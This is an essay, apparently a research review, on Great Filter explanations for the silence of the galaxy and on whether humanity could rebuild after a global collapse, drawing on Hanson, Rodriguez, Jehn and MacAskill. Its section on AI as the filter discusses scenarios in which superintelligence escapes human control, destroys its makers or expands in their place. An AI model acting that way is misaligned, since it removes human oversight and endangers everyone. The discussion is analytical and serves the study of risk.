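Hanson argues in *Two Types of Future Filters* that a disaster could kill every human and still not be a filter, because the filter concerns whether a planet ever produces an expanding civilisation, whatever species builds it. Killing all life on Earth is very hard. Nothing has done so yet, so it is unlikely to happen in the next million years, which should be plenty of time to start expanding. Disasters that destroy civilisation or kill all humans are much easier to imagine, but other complex life would survive most of them.

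Hanson estimates that Earth can support life for another 1.5 billion years. In the hard-steps model, this is about as long as the typical gap between hard steps, so evolution is unlikely to have passed one in the last half billion years. The largest brains have also grown fairly steadily over that period, which suggests that big brains were not a hard step. Even a catastrophe that killed most multicellular life would probably leave complex cells and sexual reproduction in place, and evolution would have plenty of time to produce something like us again. Hanson concludes that such a disaster would delay expansion but not prevent it. *How the 'Great Filter' could affect tech advances in space* (Howell, 2014) quotes him on a milder case: if human survivors needed 10,000 years to rebuild civilisation, "that's hardly a blink of an eye".

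Hanson's estimates of the time left for life on Earth vary. *Hope For A Lumpy Filter* gives 1.75 to 3.25 billion years for life in general. Hanson (2020), in *Try-try or try-once Great Filter?*, gives 0.8 to 1.5 billion for life with complex cells. A later post, *Our Likely Future Filter*, gives only half a billion for advanced life. The estimates probably differ partly because microbes tolerate conditions that would kill animals. The usual estimate for complex life is about a billion years, which makes Hanson's 1.5 billion somewhat high and his half a billion low. Naudé and the forum post *Great filter hard step math explained intuitively* both use the usual estimate. Naudé's reason is that the Sun will by then be hot enough to evaporate the oceans and disrupt the carbon dioxide cycle.

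A shorter remaining time weakens the argument because evolution has less time to try again and because the hard steps should lie closer together. If only half a billion years remain, a hard step within the last half billion would no longer be surprising, and human intelligence might have been one. Carter's list of six hard steps, which Naudé reproduces, ends with the emergence of our civilisation. If that was a hard step, evolution would be unlikely to repeat it in time, so human extinction would probably end the Earth's chances too.

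Mills and colleagues, by contrast, argue that humans appeared fairly soon after the air had enough oxygen to support them, which suggests that intelligence evolves readily once conditions allow. But humans are the only known case, so nobody can say how long intelligence would take to evolve a second time.

### Steps with one attempt and steps with many

Hanson's 2020 post describes a planet as rising through levels, from dead chemistry to life, then intelligence, then a civilisation that is visible from far away. At some levels, it has to wait for a fixed time. For example, enough oxygen for animals may have taken 1.9 billion years to build up. Failure only delays a planet at a try-try level, but leaves it stuck for good at a try-once level.

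The genetic code may have been a try-once step. After organisms using one code had filled the planet, they would have crowded out any newcomer with a different code. If the first code to spread had been a poor one, life might never have got another chance.

Hanson gives a reason to suspect that many past steps were try-once steps. Try-try steps favour big planets, because more living matter makes more attempts. A planet with four times the Earth's radius has sixteen times its surface, and over six hard steps this would multiply its chance of success by 16⁶, or about 17 million. There are many such planets, yet we find ourselves on a small one. Larger planets also contain much more water and may have other drawbacks that nobody has identified, so Hanson regards the evidence against a history of try-try steps as substantial but perhaps not overwhelming. Try-once steps would avoid the problem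 because they give planets of every size the same chance.

*Our Likely Future Filter* argues that any large step still ahead is also try-once. A hard try-try step would take hundreds of millions of years, and a technological civilisation will probably expand or fail much sooner. But a failure is final only if something prevents later attempts. The disaster might leave no complex life, or the same obstacle might stop every new civilisation. A surviving regime might also suppress further attempts, as would Hanson's main candidate, a world government that forbids colonisation.

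The "two types" in Hanson's earlier title are disasters caused by too little coordination, such as war, and disasters caused by too much, such as a permanent ban on expansion. Both worried Hanson about equally.

### Five hundred attempts

Suppose that the Earth has half a billion years left and that, whenever a disaster wipes out an advanced civilisation, another takes a million years to appear. That allows 500 attempts. If each has an independent 1 per cent chance of leading to expansion, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. At least one civilisation would therefore almost certainly expand, even though any given one would be very likely to fail.

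A million years may be too short for one attempt. According to Howell's article, it took a few million years to get from modestly intelligent animals to humans. If each attempt took three million years, there would be time for about 167 attempts, and the chance that all of them fail would rise to 19 per cent.

The assumption of independence matters far more than the number of attempts. In each row of this table, the average chance of success is 1 per cent, but success is possible on some planets and impossible on others.

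| Chance of success at each attempt | Chance that all 500 attempts fail on a random planet |
|---|---|
| 1% on every planet | 0.7% |
| 2% on half of planets, zero on the rest | 50% |
| 10% on one planet in ten, zero on the rest | 90% |

In the last row, nine planets in ten have some feature that makes every attempt fail. Such a planet might lack a resource that every civilisation needs, or every industrial society there might discover the same ruinous weapon. We do not know whether the Earth has such a feature, so we cannot assume that a later species would succeed where we had failed.

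Still, a feature that stops nine planets in ten is too weak to explain the silence, because almost all the remaining planets would produce an expansion. If M planets each get R attempts, and each attempt has a chance p of success, the expected number of expansions is at most M × R × p. Later attempts on one planet count much like extra civilisations on other planets. With a million planets and 500 attempts on each, p can't be much more than one in 500 million if it is to explain the silence.

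Hanson's argument works well for ruling out accidents as the filter, since they would spare some later civilisation, but it does little to rule out a cause of failure that almost every technological species shares. Anything reliable enough to stop a million civilisations on separate worlds would probably also stop the next 500 on Earth.

### Extinction and collapse

Natural disasters are too random to be a filter. Wilman and colleagues report that an asteroid about 10 kilometres across hits the Earth roughly every 100 million years, and that a catastrophic supernova or gamma-ray burst strikes about once every billion years. A civilisation that needed a million years to begin expanding would have about a 1 per cent chance of being hit by such an asteroid first. The five great mass extinctions of the last half billion years also left plenty of survivors. Bostrom argued in 2008 that some civilisations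 would be lucky, and that some of those could go on to colonise the universe.

War is a better candidate, because a risk that never goes away can eventually stop almost every civilisation. Naudé uses the standard formula (1 − p)ᵀ for the chance of avoiding a nuclear exchange for T years, where p is the chance of one each year. The result approaches zero as T grows. For only one civilisation in a million to get through a thousand years, the yearly risk of ruin would have to average about 1.4 per cent. Over ten thousand years, 0.14 per cent would be enough.

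Those figures are not absurd, but the risk would have to stay that high in almost every civilisation, however it was governed and whatever it learned. If one civilisation in a thousand found an early way to make itself safe, a thousand out of a million would survive. A nuclear war also would not always end a civilisation for good. Hanson judges that even a full-scale nuclear war today would not stop a new civilisation from arising on Earth in the time available. An engineered disease that killed only humans would leave other animals, whose descendants might evolve to build a civilisation.

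An unrecovered collapse leaves people alive, so they could try to rebuild many times. If a new civilisation could arise every 10,000 years, half a billion years would allow 50,000 of them. Collapse would be a filter only if, on almost every planet where a civilisation like ours arises, it had a cause that no later society could overcome.

Naudé suggests that resource depletion or climate change could repeatedly cause this kind of collapse. Each time, people would fall back into "Malthusian stagnation", in which population growth absorbs the gains from new technology, as it did before about 1700. They would never be rich or stable enough to get the energy needed to leave the planet. If the missing resource could never be replaced, this cycle could last as long as the planet did. But Naudé's argument for collapse relies heavily on an analogy between economic growth and a tumour, which does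 not show that every civilisation must collapse or that each recovery must end the same way. Bostrom's objection that a cycle with any steady chance of ending will probably end soon is also much stronger when the cycle has to continue on a million planets.

### Civilisations that stop growing

Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, suggest that civilisations fail to fill the galaxy because they cannot keep growing exponentially. A planet has a finite mass and receives sunlight at a roughly constant rate, so its inhabitants must eventually either slow their growth or collapse. Haqq-Misra and Baum find both patterns among human societies. The !Kung San of the Kalahari did not expand exponentially. On the account the paper follows, the Easter Islanders depleted their resources and lost much of their population, though some people remained. If the same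 is true elsewhere, there may be many slow-growing or collapsed civilisations that we have not noticed.

Exponential growth on one planet has to end. Wilman and colleagues note that if human energy use kept rising by 2.6 per cent a year, the waste heat would start to warm the Earth directly by 2250. A stable population could avoid this. At 75 gigajoules per person per year, which they consider enough for a high quality of life, even several times today's population could get its energy from solar panels covering less than a tenth of the land.

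However, a civilisation can spread through space without growing exponentially. If its frontier advances at a constant speed, the volume behind it grows only as the cube of time, and the populations already settled there can stay constant. The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so even a civilisation that averaged one ten-thousandth of the speed of light would cross it in a billion years. Slow growth could therefore explain the silence only if almost every old civilisation spread more slowly than that, or stopped.

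A civilisation could collapse later, after settling much of the galaxy. Haqq-Misra and Baum call the result a "graveyard civilisation" and suggest looking for its artefacts in our solar system. This explanation requires the collapse to reach every settled star and leave no ruins that we have detected. It also requires that no galactic civilisation slowed down in time to save itself. Haqq-Misra and Baum accept that one could in principle have done so, but infer that none has because we have detected no such civilisation.

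*The Grass of the Universe* (2024) develops the same idea in terms of environmental politics. The essay argues that a lasting civilisation would keep its economy steady or shrink it, and would be "too busy saving its planetary environment" to make itself conspicuous. It cites Wong and Bartlett's 2022 paper on "asymptotic burnout" and "homeostatic awakening", in which a civilisation whose growth outruns its resources either burns out or sees the danger and deliberately stops growing.

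Burnout is a kind of collapse, so it could be a filter only if later attempts to recover also failed. Deliberate levelling-off has the same weakness that Hanson found in other stay-at-home theories, because nearly every civilisation would have to choose it and every group within each one would have to keep to it. Falling birth rates might have a similar effect without anyone choosing it.

Haqq-Misra and Baum stress that a slower-growing humanity could still colonise space, so levelling off need not mean stagnation in Bostrom's sense.

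### What if technology has a low ceiling?

Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, prefers the least dramatic explanation and calls the approach "radical mundanity". On this view, the galaxy contains a modest number of civilisations, perhaps 100,000, and all of them reach a technological plateau without another leap comparable to harnessing electricity. They send no powerful beacons and build no Dyson spheres, either because such projects are impossible or because nobody needs that much power.

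A ceiling set by physics has a great advantage as a filter over any explanation based on politics or psychology, because physical laws are the same everywhere. The ceiling would apply to every civilisation, whatever its biology or form of government, and it would be permanent.

But a civilisation at the ceiling Corbet describes could still travel between stars. A probe as fast as New Horizons, which flew past Pluto in 2015, would reach the nearest star in about 100,000 years, and proposed fusion rockets could travel at 12 per cent of the speed of light. A civilisation with self-replicating probes would need to launch only a few. Corbet therefore has to explain why civilisations don't send them. Corbet argues that explorers would eventually get bored of finding civilisations much like their own, and would worry that swarms of intelligent probes might turn dangerous.

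Corbet admits that this may be the weakest part of the argument. If 100,000 civilisations could have sent out probes that filled the galaxy and none did, each can have had little more than a one in 100,000 chance of doing so. A few enthusiasts, or one government that plans far ahead, would be enough to make a civilisation the exception.

Bostrom defines technological maturity by what is feasible, so if technology has a low ceiling, a civilisation that reaches it is mature. Humanity could then remain at a modest level forever and fail to pass the Great Filter without having stagnated in his sense.

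### Could AI be the filter?

Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, argues that AI develops much faster than space travel. A civilisation would therefore face superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than its makers, before it had a self-sufficient settlement on a second planet. A war fought with automated weapons might destroy it, or a superintelligence that had no use for living things might. Garrett estimates that technical civilisations typically last only 100 to 200 years. With optimistic values for the other terms in the Drake equation, the number broadcasting in our galaxy at any time is about 0.01 times their lifetime in years, which gives one or two. This fits the failure of radio searches to find any.

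The same figures create a difficulty that Garrett does not address. If 0.01 civilisations arise each year, the galaxy would have produced about 100 million of them over ten billion years. Short lifetimes easily explain why we do not hear them. But for AI to explain why none has colonised the galaxy, it would have to stop all but about one in 100 million.

In *SIA says AI is no big threat*, Grace raises the objection that an AI that destroyed its makers might also expand in their place. If an AI escaped human control and reshaped the reachable universe to suit its goals, humanity might be dead, but our star would have passed the entire Great Filter. If AIs had done this elsewhere, we should see the results. Grace infers that such an "AI explosion" in our future is less likely than we would otherwise think, because it would require the whole filter to lie behind us. The self-indication assumption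 strengthens the inference by favouring theories in which many civilisations reach our stage.

Garrett acknowledges that machines would be well suited to interstellar travel and could spread through the galaxy. He treats the absence of galaxy-spanning civilisations as further evidence of a filter, but says little about what would stop the machines. Wilman and colleagues accept that superintelligence could threaten humanity within a few centuries, but find the implications for the Great Filter "less clear-cut" because the idea that superintelligence would also endanger itself is more speculative.

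AI could still be a filter if it usually died along with its makers, for example in a nuclear war, or if it survived but stayed at home. A 2026 article by Popov, discussed in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, argues that a surviving AI would stay at home because expansion serves a human desire for prestige, which a rational AI would not share. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry* accepts this account of human motives but replies that what is rational depends on one's goals. An AI that wanted to preserve knowledge or reduce the risk of extinction would have good reason to send probes or archives to other stars, even if it did so quietly. AIs might have many different goals, so it is hard to see why almost all of them would stay at home.

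Wilman and colleagues also review the "deadly probes" hypothesis, in which stealthy self-replicating machines destroy young civilisations before they can expand. This could meet all three requirements, but only after at least one civilisation had spread its machines through the galaxy. According to Howell's article, Hanson doubts that it would work for long, because probes from different makers would fight one another.

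In Naudé's account, the Industrial Revolution is the main filter, and superintelligence would bring the end forward by speeding up growth. Naudé supposes that the economy grows by 35 per cent a year and that energy use grows nine-tenths as fast. Energy use would then rise from 18 terawatts to about 220,000, at which point waste heat would boil the oceans. The paper variously gives the time required as 26 years and about 30; the stated growth rate gives 30. Naudé notes that heat would make the Earth unliveable for humans well before then. But the calculation assumes that growth continues on the Earth's surface regardless of the damage. A civilisation could escape by halting growth or moving industry into space, so heat could be a filter only if almost every civilisation failed to do either.

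### If the filter is behind us

If we are the first civilisation in the region we can observe, there are no earlier failures to explain, and we can learn little from the silence about the dangers ahead. Sandberg and colleagues complain that people adopt ideas such as universal self-destruction because they would explain the silence, without independent evidence for them.

A danger can be large for humanity and still contribute almost nothing to the filter. Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six, a figure that Naudé cites. A one in six chance of failure reduces the number of successful civilisations by a factor of only 1.2, whereas Hanson's original filter was a factor of 10²². Even a 99 per cent chance of failure would account for two of those 22 powers of ten.

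The requirements for a filter are therefore a poor guide to which risk is greatest for us. An engineered pandemic does not meet them because some civilisations would escape it, but ours might not. Grace's objection shows that expansionist AIs have not destroyed civilisations all over the visible universe. But if there were hardly any civilisations to destroy, the lack of such destruction is no evidence that we could build such an AI safely.

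## Would humanity rebuild after a global collapse?

Collapse without recovery is too unreliable to explain why we see no sign of a million other civilisations, but a single case would be enough to ruin humanity's long-term future. To recover, enough people would have to survive the disaster, their descendants would have to restart farming and then industry, and the civilisation they built would have to get at least as far as ours. The chances multiply, so if each of these stages had a 90 per cent chance of success, humanity would have about a 73 per cent chance of getting through all three.

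### Do enough people survive?

In 2020 the researcher Luisa Rodriguez analysed whether civilisation's collapse would lead to human extinction within about a generation in three scenarios. She counted civilisation as collapsed if nearly all the world's critical systems, including industrial farming, power, water, transport and effective government, produced little or nothing for more than six months.

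| Deaths | Survivors | Other damage | Chance of extinction within a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None (for example, a pandemic) | "Exceedingly unlikely" |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure and a nuclear winter | "Very unlikely" |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | The same, perhaps with biological weapons as well | "Fairly unlikely" |

Rodriguez's best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 8,000 and 80,000, even if the climate and infrastructure are intact.

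That number is so low because a very small group could repopulate the Earth. Rodriguez puts the minimum viable population, the smallest with enough genetic diversity to do so, at between 100 and 1,000 people with a reasonable balance of the sexes. A smaller group might also survive. The 10 million Ashkenazi Jews alive today descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several inherited diseases, but their population still grew rapidly.

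Finding food would be a more immediate problem than inbreeding. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how fit, well-supplied European explorers starved in places where local people lived comfortably. The Franklin expedition, more than 100 men stranded in the Arctic, died slowly because they could not hunt as the Inuit did. Most city dwellers would be just as helpless. But between one and two billion people are subsistence farmers, and Rodriguez expects that at least a tenth of them could carry on. She also checked a popular survival handbook for the knowledge that Henrich's explorers had lacked, and found almost all of it there.

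People without these skills would have some time to learn them, because a disaster that kills people leaves many of their supplies behind. Rodriguez calls this time the "grace period", following Lewis Dartnell's book *The Knowledge*, a guide to restarting civilisation. Its length is unclear. In her written analysis, she estimates several months to a year if billions survive. But in an interview, *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), she estimated that if half the population died, the food in shops would last days and the grain reserves a week or two. With far fewer survivors, there would be plenty for everyone until the food spoiled.

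Rodriguez expects survivors to fight over these supplies until their numbers fall to what the land can support. She and most of the experts she consulted doubt that the pandemic scenario would lead to a collapse, but if it did, she thinks only 10 to 100 million of the four billion people who survived the pandemic would live through the fighting and hunger. One commenter on her analysis considers this far too pessimistic, arguing that half the population would need only half the food and could keep the best half of the farmland, power plants and oil wells. The commenter adds that survivors could harvest the crops already in the ground and eat the world's billion or so cattle. Another commenter replied that workers would probably stay at home during such a deadly pandemic, so industry would fail anyway. Survivors would then have to make hand tools and animal-drawn equipment quickly to farm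 by pre-industrial methods. This dispute affects the expected death toll much more than the chance that anyone would survive.

Rodriguez's main argument against extinction is that the survivors would be scattered, and every group would have to fail. If there are n groups, each with a chance w of dying out, and their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is wⁿ. For 800,000 survivors, this gives:

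| People per group | Number of groups | Extinction if each group has a 90% chance of dying out | Extinction if each has a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 800 | Practically zero | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 80 | 1 in 4,600 | 45% |
| 100,000 | 8 | 43% | 92% |

Rodriguez thinks the last column is too pessimistic for groups this large. She puts the chance that a group of 100,000 dies out at 80 per cent at most, which makes the chance of human extinction at most 17 per cent.

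The result depends heavily on whether each group's survival is independent of the others'. If there is a 10 per cent chance of something that would kill every group, such as a persistent disease that reaches them all, the chance of extinction is at least 10 per cent, however many groups there are. Rodriguez acknowledges that a shared cause would raise her figures, but expects most disasters to be milder in some places than in others. She worries more about all the survivors ending up in one small region, such as part of Australia, where a single drought or attack could kill everyone.

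In a nuclear winter, soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests, but some regions would cool much less than others. In the models that Rodriguez cites, a war between the United States and Russia cools the Northern Hemisphere by 10 to 30 °C and the Southern by only 5 to 10 °C. Farming should still be possible in New Zealand and Australia, and perhaps in parts of South America and central Africa. The cold would last ten years at most. Rodriguez also estimates that a war today could leave lethal fallout on up to 7.5 per cent of the Northern Hemisphere's land, a figure scaled down from a study of the much larger arsenals of the 1980s.

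Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 review, *Extinction of the human species*, cites a more recent model by Xia and colleagues (2022), which estimates that famine could kill over two billion people after a war between India and Pakistan, and over five billion after one between the United States and Russia. Reisner and colleagues (2019) had predicted less soot and a milder outcome. Even five billion deaths would leave about three billion people alive, several times as many as in Rodriguez's second scenario. Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, and that extinction is "a very high bar" even for several disasters combined.

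These arguments are strongest for disasters that do their damage and then stop. The review also covers mirror bacteria, synthetic organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in natural life. In 2024 a group of biologists called for a halt to research aimed at making them, because they could probably evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants and might spread very widely. The commenter who thought Rodriguez too pessimistic about food expects most of the extinction risk from war to come from future arsenals, with millions of nuclear weapons, many kinds of engineered disease and billions of drones hunting down survivors.

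Rodriguez describes her work as a first step, and she spent only one to three hours on most of the component questions. But her estimates could be badly wrong without changing the conclusion, because even 800,000 people are at least 800 times the minimum viable population.

### The Bronze Age, Rome and the Black Death

Civilisations have collapsed many times, and new ones have always followed. A Happier World, a video channel, discusses several cases in its summary of a chapter from William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. Between about 1200 and 1150 BC, Mycenaean Greece and the Hittite civilisation fell, and Egypt and Assyria grew much weaker. Historians still disagree about the cause. Rome, the first city to pass a million inhabitants, shrank sharply in the fifth century AD, and the western empire collapsed a few decades later. The city's population did not exceed its ancient peak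 until the 1930s. In the fourteenth century the Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans, and about a tenth of the world's population. Europe's population recovered within two centuries, and its technology and economy suffered little lasting harm.

Past recoveries are weak evidence about a global collapse because the disasters were all regional. The Greeks lost writing after the Mycenaean palaces fell, and regained it about four centuries later by adapting the alphabet of the Phoenicians, who had never stopped writing. The eastern half of the Roman Empire outlived the western half by nearly a thousand years. The Black Death hardly counts as a collapse, since it killed people but left their tools, books and institutions in place. According to A Happier World, no collapse on record has killed more than a fifth of the world's population.

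The population of Rome is also a poor measure of recovery, because it reflects only one city. London passed a million people around 1800, and European technology had overtaken Roman technology well before then.

The collapse in the Americas after 1492 came closer in scale to Rodriguez's second scenario. *Extinction of the human species* cites an estimate by Koch and colleagues (2019) that epidemics brought by European colonists killed 90 per cent of the indigenous population. But the colonists also conquered the survivors, so we can't tell how those societies would have rebuilt if left alone.

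Hiroshima is a much more hopeful case. The atomic bomb killed about 140,000 people and damaged or destroyed 90 per cent of the buildings. Yet A Happier World reports that some trains were running and the water pumps were working again within days, and that the population recovered within a decade. However, the rest of Japan could help Hiroshima, and after a global collapse there would be no outside help.

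Whether people could rebuild from books and ruins alone is harder to judge. Roman concrete buildings stood for centuries and anyone could sample them, but Rodriguez told Wiblin and Harris that nobody used concrete again until about 1800. Japan, by contrast, modernised very quickly in the nineteenth century, partly by sending people to Europe to study machines and bring some home to take apart. Rodriguez found only one case, involving stolen missile designs in the Cold War, in which people wanted a technology, knew roughly how it worked and still could not reproduce it. But the Japanese visitors could see European factories at work and question the people who ran them, whereas a few generations after a global collapse, nobody with that experience would still be alive.

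### How long would rebuilding take?

*How long until recovery after collapse?* (Jehn, 2024) estimates how long it would take to get from hunting and gathering to modern industry by adding up the time for three steps.

The first is the move to settled farming. Jehn drew on a study by Riris and colleagues (2024), who used radiocarbon dates to trace changes in human populations over the last 30,000 years. Larger populations leave more remains, so the number of dated finds from a period is a rough guide to its population. Most of the declines they found lasted between 100 and 500 years, and the longest lasted about 2,000. Jehn uses these recoveries as a proxy for how long a society takes to become more complex. This is a rough proxy, but archaeological evidence from the Near East also suggests that farming took about 2,000 years to become established there.

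The second step, from early farming to a complex pre-industrial state, took about 2,500 years on average in 23 regions studied by Wand and Hoyer (2024). Jehn puts the last step, to modern industry, at about 500 years, because the share of Europeans working on the land began to fall around 1500. China made most of this transition in 50 years, but it could learn from countries that were already industrialised. All the steps together take about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500.

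All three figures come from places where the step happened, so they measure how long success takes but not how likely it is. Jehn thinks the first step may be unlikely, because people existed for most of 200,000 years without taking it, although the stable, warm climate since the last ice age may explain why they eventually did. The second step has happened many times, sometimes independently, as in China, Europe and the Americas. Industry arose only once, in Great Britain, and spread from there. Historians still disagree about why it began there, so it is hard to say whether it would begin again.

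However, survivors would probably not have to start from hunting and gathering. If even a small fraction of today's subsistence farmers kept planting, survivors would not need to repeat the least likely of Jehn's steps, and the remaining two would take about 3,000 years. In her interview with Wiblin and Harris, Rodriguez estimated that recovery would take "a couple of thousands of years at the longest", reasoning that people would know advanced technology was possible and would have examples to study.

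A recovery lasting a few thousand years would expose humanity to little extra danger from nature. *Extinction of the human species* cites an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues (2019), based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, that natural causes have less than a one in 870,000 chance of wiping us out in any given year. This comes to less than 0.25 per cent over 2,000 years and less than 1 per cent over 8,500 years. The researcher Seth Baum has cautioned that our ancestors' record may understate the danger of natural disasters striking a fragile modern civilisation. That fragility would matter less to scattered farming communities, which depend far less on distant suppliers. A slow recovery would therefore be tolerable as long as it did not stall, which would be most likely to happen in rebuilding industry.

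### Could industry start again without easy coal?

Many people suspect that industrial civilisation is something a planet can build only once. The argument runs as follows:

1. An industrial revolution requires cheap, concentrated energy, both to make materials such as iron, brick and glass and to drive machines. Britain got it from coal.
2. Miners and drillers take the easiest deposits first. The coal and oil that remain are mostly deeper or more remote, and extracting them takes modern machinery.
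3. Only an industrial society can build that machinery. A society without industry might therefore be unable to reach the fuel it would need to begin.
4. Other shortages would make things worse. People have largely used up the guano deposits that once supplied phosphorus for fertiliser, and much of the phosphorus spread on fields ends up in the sea. Poorer harvests would leave fewer people free to do anything but farm. We have also mined many of the richest ores and scattered the metal through buildings, machines and rubbish dumps all over the world, where much of it will rust.

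Dartnell wrote in the 2015 essay *Out of the Ashes* that an industrial revolution without coal would be "at a minimum, very difficult". A reader commenting on Jehn's article goes further, arguing that industrialisation was only possible because of a growing supply of finite fuels. The reader adds that industrial farming uses about 13 calories of fossil energy for every calorie of food. On this view, the decline of those fuels would bring industrial society down and prevent anyone from rebuilding it.

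The weakest point in the argument is its claim about coal. Rodriguez told Wiblin and Harris that one surface mine in the western United States still has more coal within reach of a shovel than people used in roughly the first sixty years of the Industrial Revolution. As Wiblin remembers it, we have burned closer to 10 per cent than 100 per cent of all known coal. But a large deposit would only help people who lived near it or could ship coal from it, and the easiest deposits are still shrinking. A Happier World warns that if accessible coal ran out, 80 million survivors would find it extremely hard to industrialise, and gives this as another reason to close coal-fired power stations soon.

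Charcoal, which is made by heating wood with very little air, could replace some of the coal. Brazil still produces it in large quantities. It requires too much forest to be the main fuel for eight billion people, but a population of a few million would have more than enough. Flowing water could supply power. During the war of the 1990s, people in Bosnia generated electricity by taking engines out of cars and setting them up in rivers.

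Farmers managed without mined phosphorus for most of history by returning plant matter and manure to the soil. Yields would be lower than today's, but a much smaller population could choose the best land. Rodriguez says the same of many other resources. We need vast quantities to maintain our present abundance, but a recovering society could begin with far less.

Metal might even be easier to obtain than it was the first time. Our ancestors had to find and smelt ore, whereas survivors could melt down scrap from cities. They could also start with very little equipment. *The Knowledge* explains how to make a simple kiln, use it to fire better bricks, and use those to build a furnace hot enough for cast iron. Rodriguez describes metalworkers who have made a whole workshop from scrap, starting with basic tools and using each to make the next.

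But scrap does not last forever. Wiblin notes that cars can rust beyond recognition within decades. People also lose some metal each time they melt it down. If they lost 5 per cent each time, half the stock would be gone after about 13 rounds.

Written knowledge would decay as well. A book might last only a few years in a humid place but could last for centuries in a dry one. Rodriguez calculated that of the world's roughly 120,000 libraries, at least dozens, and probably hundreds, would survive a nuclear war in climates dry enough to preserve their books. Survivors would have to recopy the books before they fell apart, which would be far easier with a printing press. Some knowledge exists only in people's heads, and some, such as how to run a power grid, is divided among so many people that nobody has all of it. According to Rodriguez's interview with Wiblin and Harris, many chemists with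 doctorates would survive if 99 per cent of people died, and critical skills would start to disappear completely only at about 99.99 per cent. Advanced electronics would probably be the hardest to recover, because making them takes such a large industrial base.

Most of these replies are much more convincing if recovery is fast. Within a century there would be usable steel, legible manuals and perhaps a few people who remembered how things had worked. After two thousand years the forests would have regrown and the shallow coal would still be there, but nearly all the scrap and most of the books would be gone. Since Jehn's method and Rodriguez's guess both allow for a recovery that takes thousands of years, survivors might have to rely mainly on charcoal, rivers and whatever coal we leave them. The resource argument doesn't rule out an industrial revolution with these resources, though it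 might be confined to a few favourable regions and take much longer than ours did.

### The same dangers again

A successful recovery would only return people to roughly today's technology, which includes the means to cause another collapse. They would re-enter what philosophers call the time of perils, the period in which humanity can destroy its civilisation but is not yet secure against doing so. They might also spend longer in it, because poorer fuels and ores would make each advance slower and more expensive. If our civilisation had an even chance of surviving this period, a successor that faced the same yearly risk for twice as long would have only a one in four chance.

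Rodriguez is confident that humanity would recover from a single collapse, but she worries about repeated collapses that continue until a natural disaster ends the cycle. She estimates that there are enough fossil fuels for at least one more attempt at rebuilding, and perhaps several, and that the shortage would become serious after about the tenth collapse.

Bostrom doubted that a cycle of collapse and recovery could continue indefinitely unless the chance of its ending kept shrinking. Dwindling resources might make the cycle less likely to end in technological maturity, but they would not make extinction any less likely. So they make a bad ending more likely, but they do not show that the cycle would continue indefinitely.

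A recovering civilisation could also stagnate because it lacks suitable energy sources, even without another war. Wiblin and Harris's interview considers a society that rebuilds on coal because it lacks accessible oil and gas. Burning two or three times as much coal as we have burned so far could cause very severe climate change. To avoid that, the society would need solar or nuclear power, but the industries that supply them might require a very large population. It could then be unable to keep burning coal safely or replace it. Rodriguez agrees that this is one of the most plausible routes to stagnation. However, the society would know about climate change from the start and could learn from the remains of our wind turbines and solar panels. Scarce coal would also push it to look for alternatives earlier.

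The politics of a rebuilt world may matter as much as its resources. A commenter on Rodriguez's analysis notes that survivors might get nuclear or biological weapons working again before they had restored law, treaties or a stable balance of power, and that many would want revenge for billions of deaths. Haydn Belfield, a researcher who wrote a 2023 book chapter on collapse and recovery, thinks it is more important to ask which ethical and political systems would dominate a recovered world than whether the world would recover. In a comment on A Happier World's video, Belfield warned that those systems might be much worse for future progress than today's. They could also be better, since people who had grown up among the ruins might take the dangers more seriously than we do. No past case helps us judge which is more likely, because no civilisation has rebuilt after destroying itself with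 nuclear or biological weapons.

### What are the chances of recovery?

Few people have published an estimate of the chance of recovery, and they do not all define recovery the same way. MacAskill gives the most definite figures. In notes to *What We Owe the Future*, he puts the chance at 95 per cent or more with today's natural resources, but below 90 per cent if we use up the easily accessible fossil fuels.

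| Source | Starting point | What counts as success | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodriguez | 99.99% dead, with infrastructure damage and a colder climate | Humanity survives for a generation | Extinction "fairly unlikely" |
| Wiblin and Harris (Rodriguez's view) | Loss of industry, and perhaps of farming | Return to today's technology | Likely, within about 2,000 years |
| MacAskill | Global collapse | Return of industry | 95% or more; below 90% without easy fossil fuels |
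| A Happier World | 99% dead | Return to where we are today | Likely, though it could take centuries |
| Jehn | Hunting and gathering | Pre-industrial civilisation | Likely, within a few thousand years |
| Jehn | Hunting and gathering | Modern industry | "Quite uncertain"; about 5,000 years if it happens |
| Belfield | Global collapse | Any eventual recovery | Failure unlikely, but impossible to rule out |

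These writers are all making personal judgements. They agree that people would probably survive and farm, and disagree mainly about whether industry would return, which MacAskill is confident of and Jehn doubts. They differ partly because Jehn imagines a fall all the way to hunting and gathering, while MacAskill and Rodriguez expect survivors to keep a good deal of knowledge and equipment. The rest of the disagreement is about how to interpret the fact that there has been only one industrial revolution. It happened fairly soon, in historical terms, after several regions had reached the necessary level of development, which suggests it was not a freak event. But one case is compatible with a wide range of probabilities, so a figure as high as 95 per cent seems overconfident, particularly if the recovery is slow.

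None of the estimates covers what happens after industry returns, which could matter a great deal. Under Greaves's rule, a collapse with a 90 per cent chance of recovery destroys 10 per cent of the expected value of the future if the new civilisation's prospects are as good as ours. If they are half as good, the loss is 55 per cent, so the collapse counts as an existential catastrophe under the 50 per cent threshold.

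## Could falling population and harder research end progress for good?

Progress could also stop without any disaster. If each advance takes more researchers than the last while the population keeps shrinking, research could slow until it stops.

### More researchers for each advance

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat long-run growth as a product:

growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity

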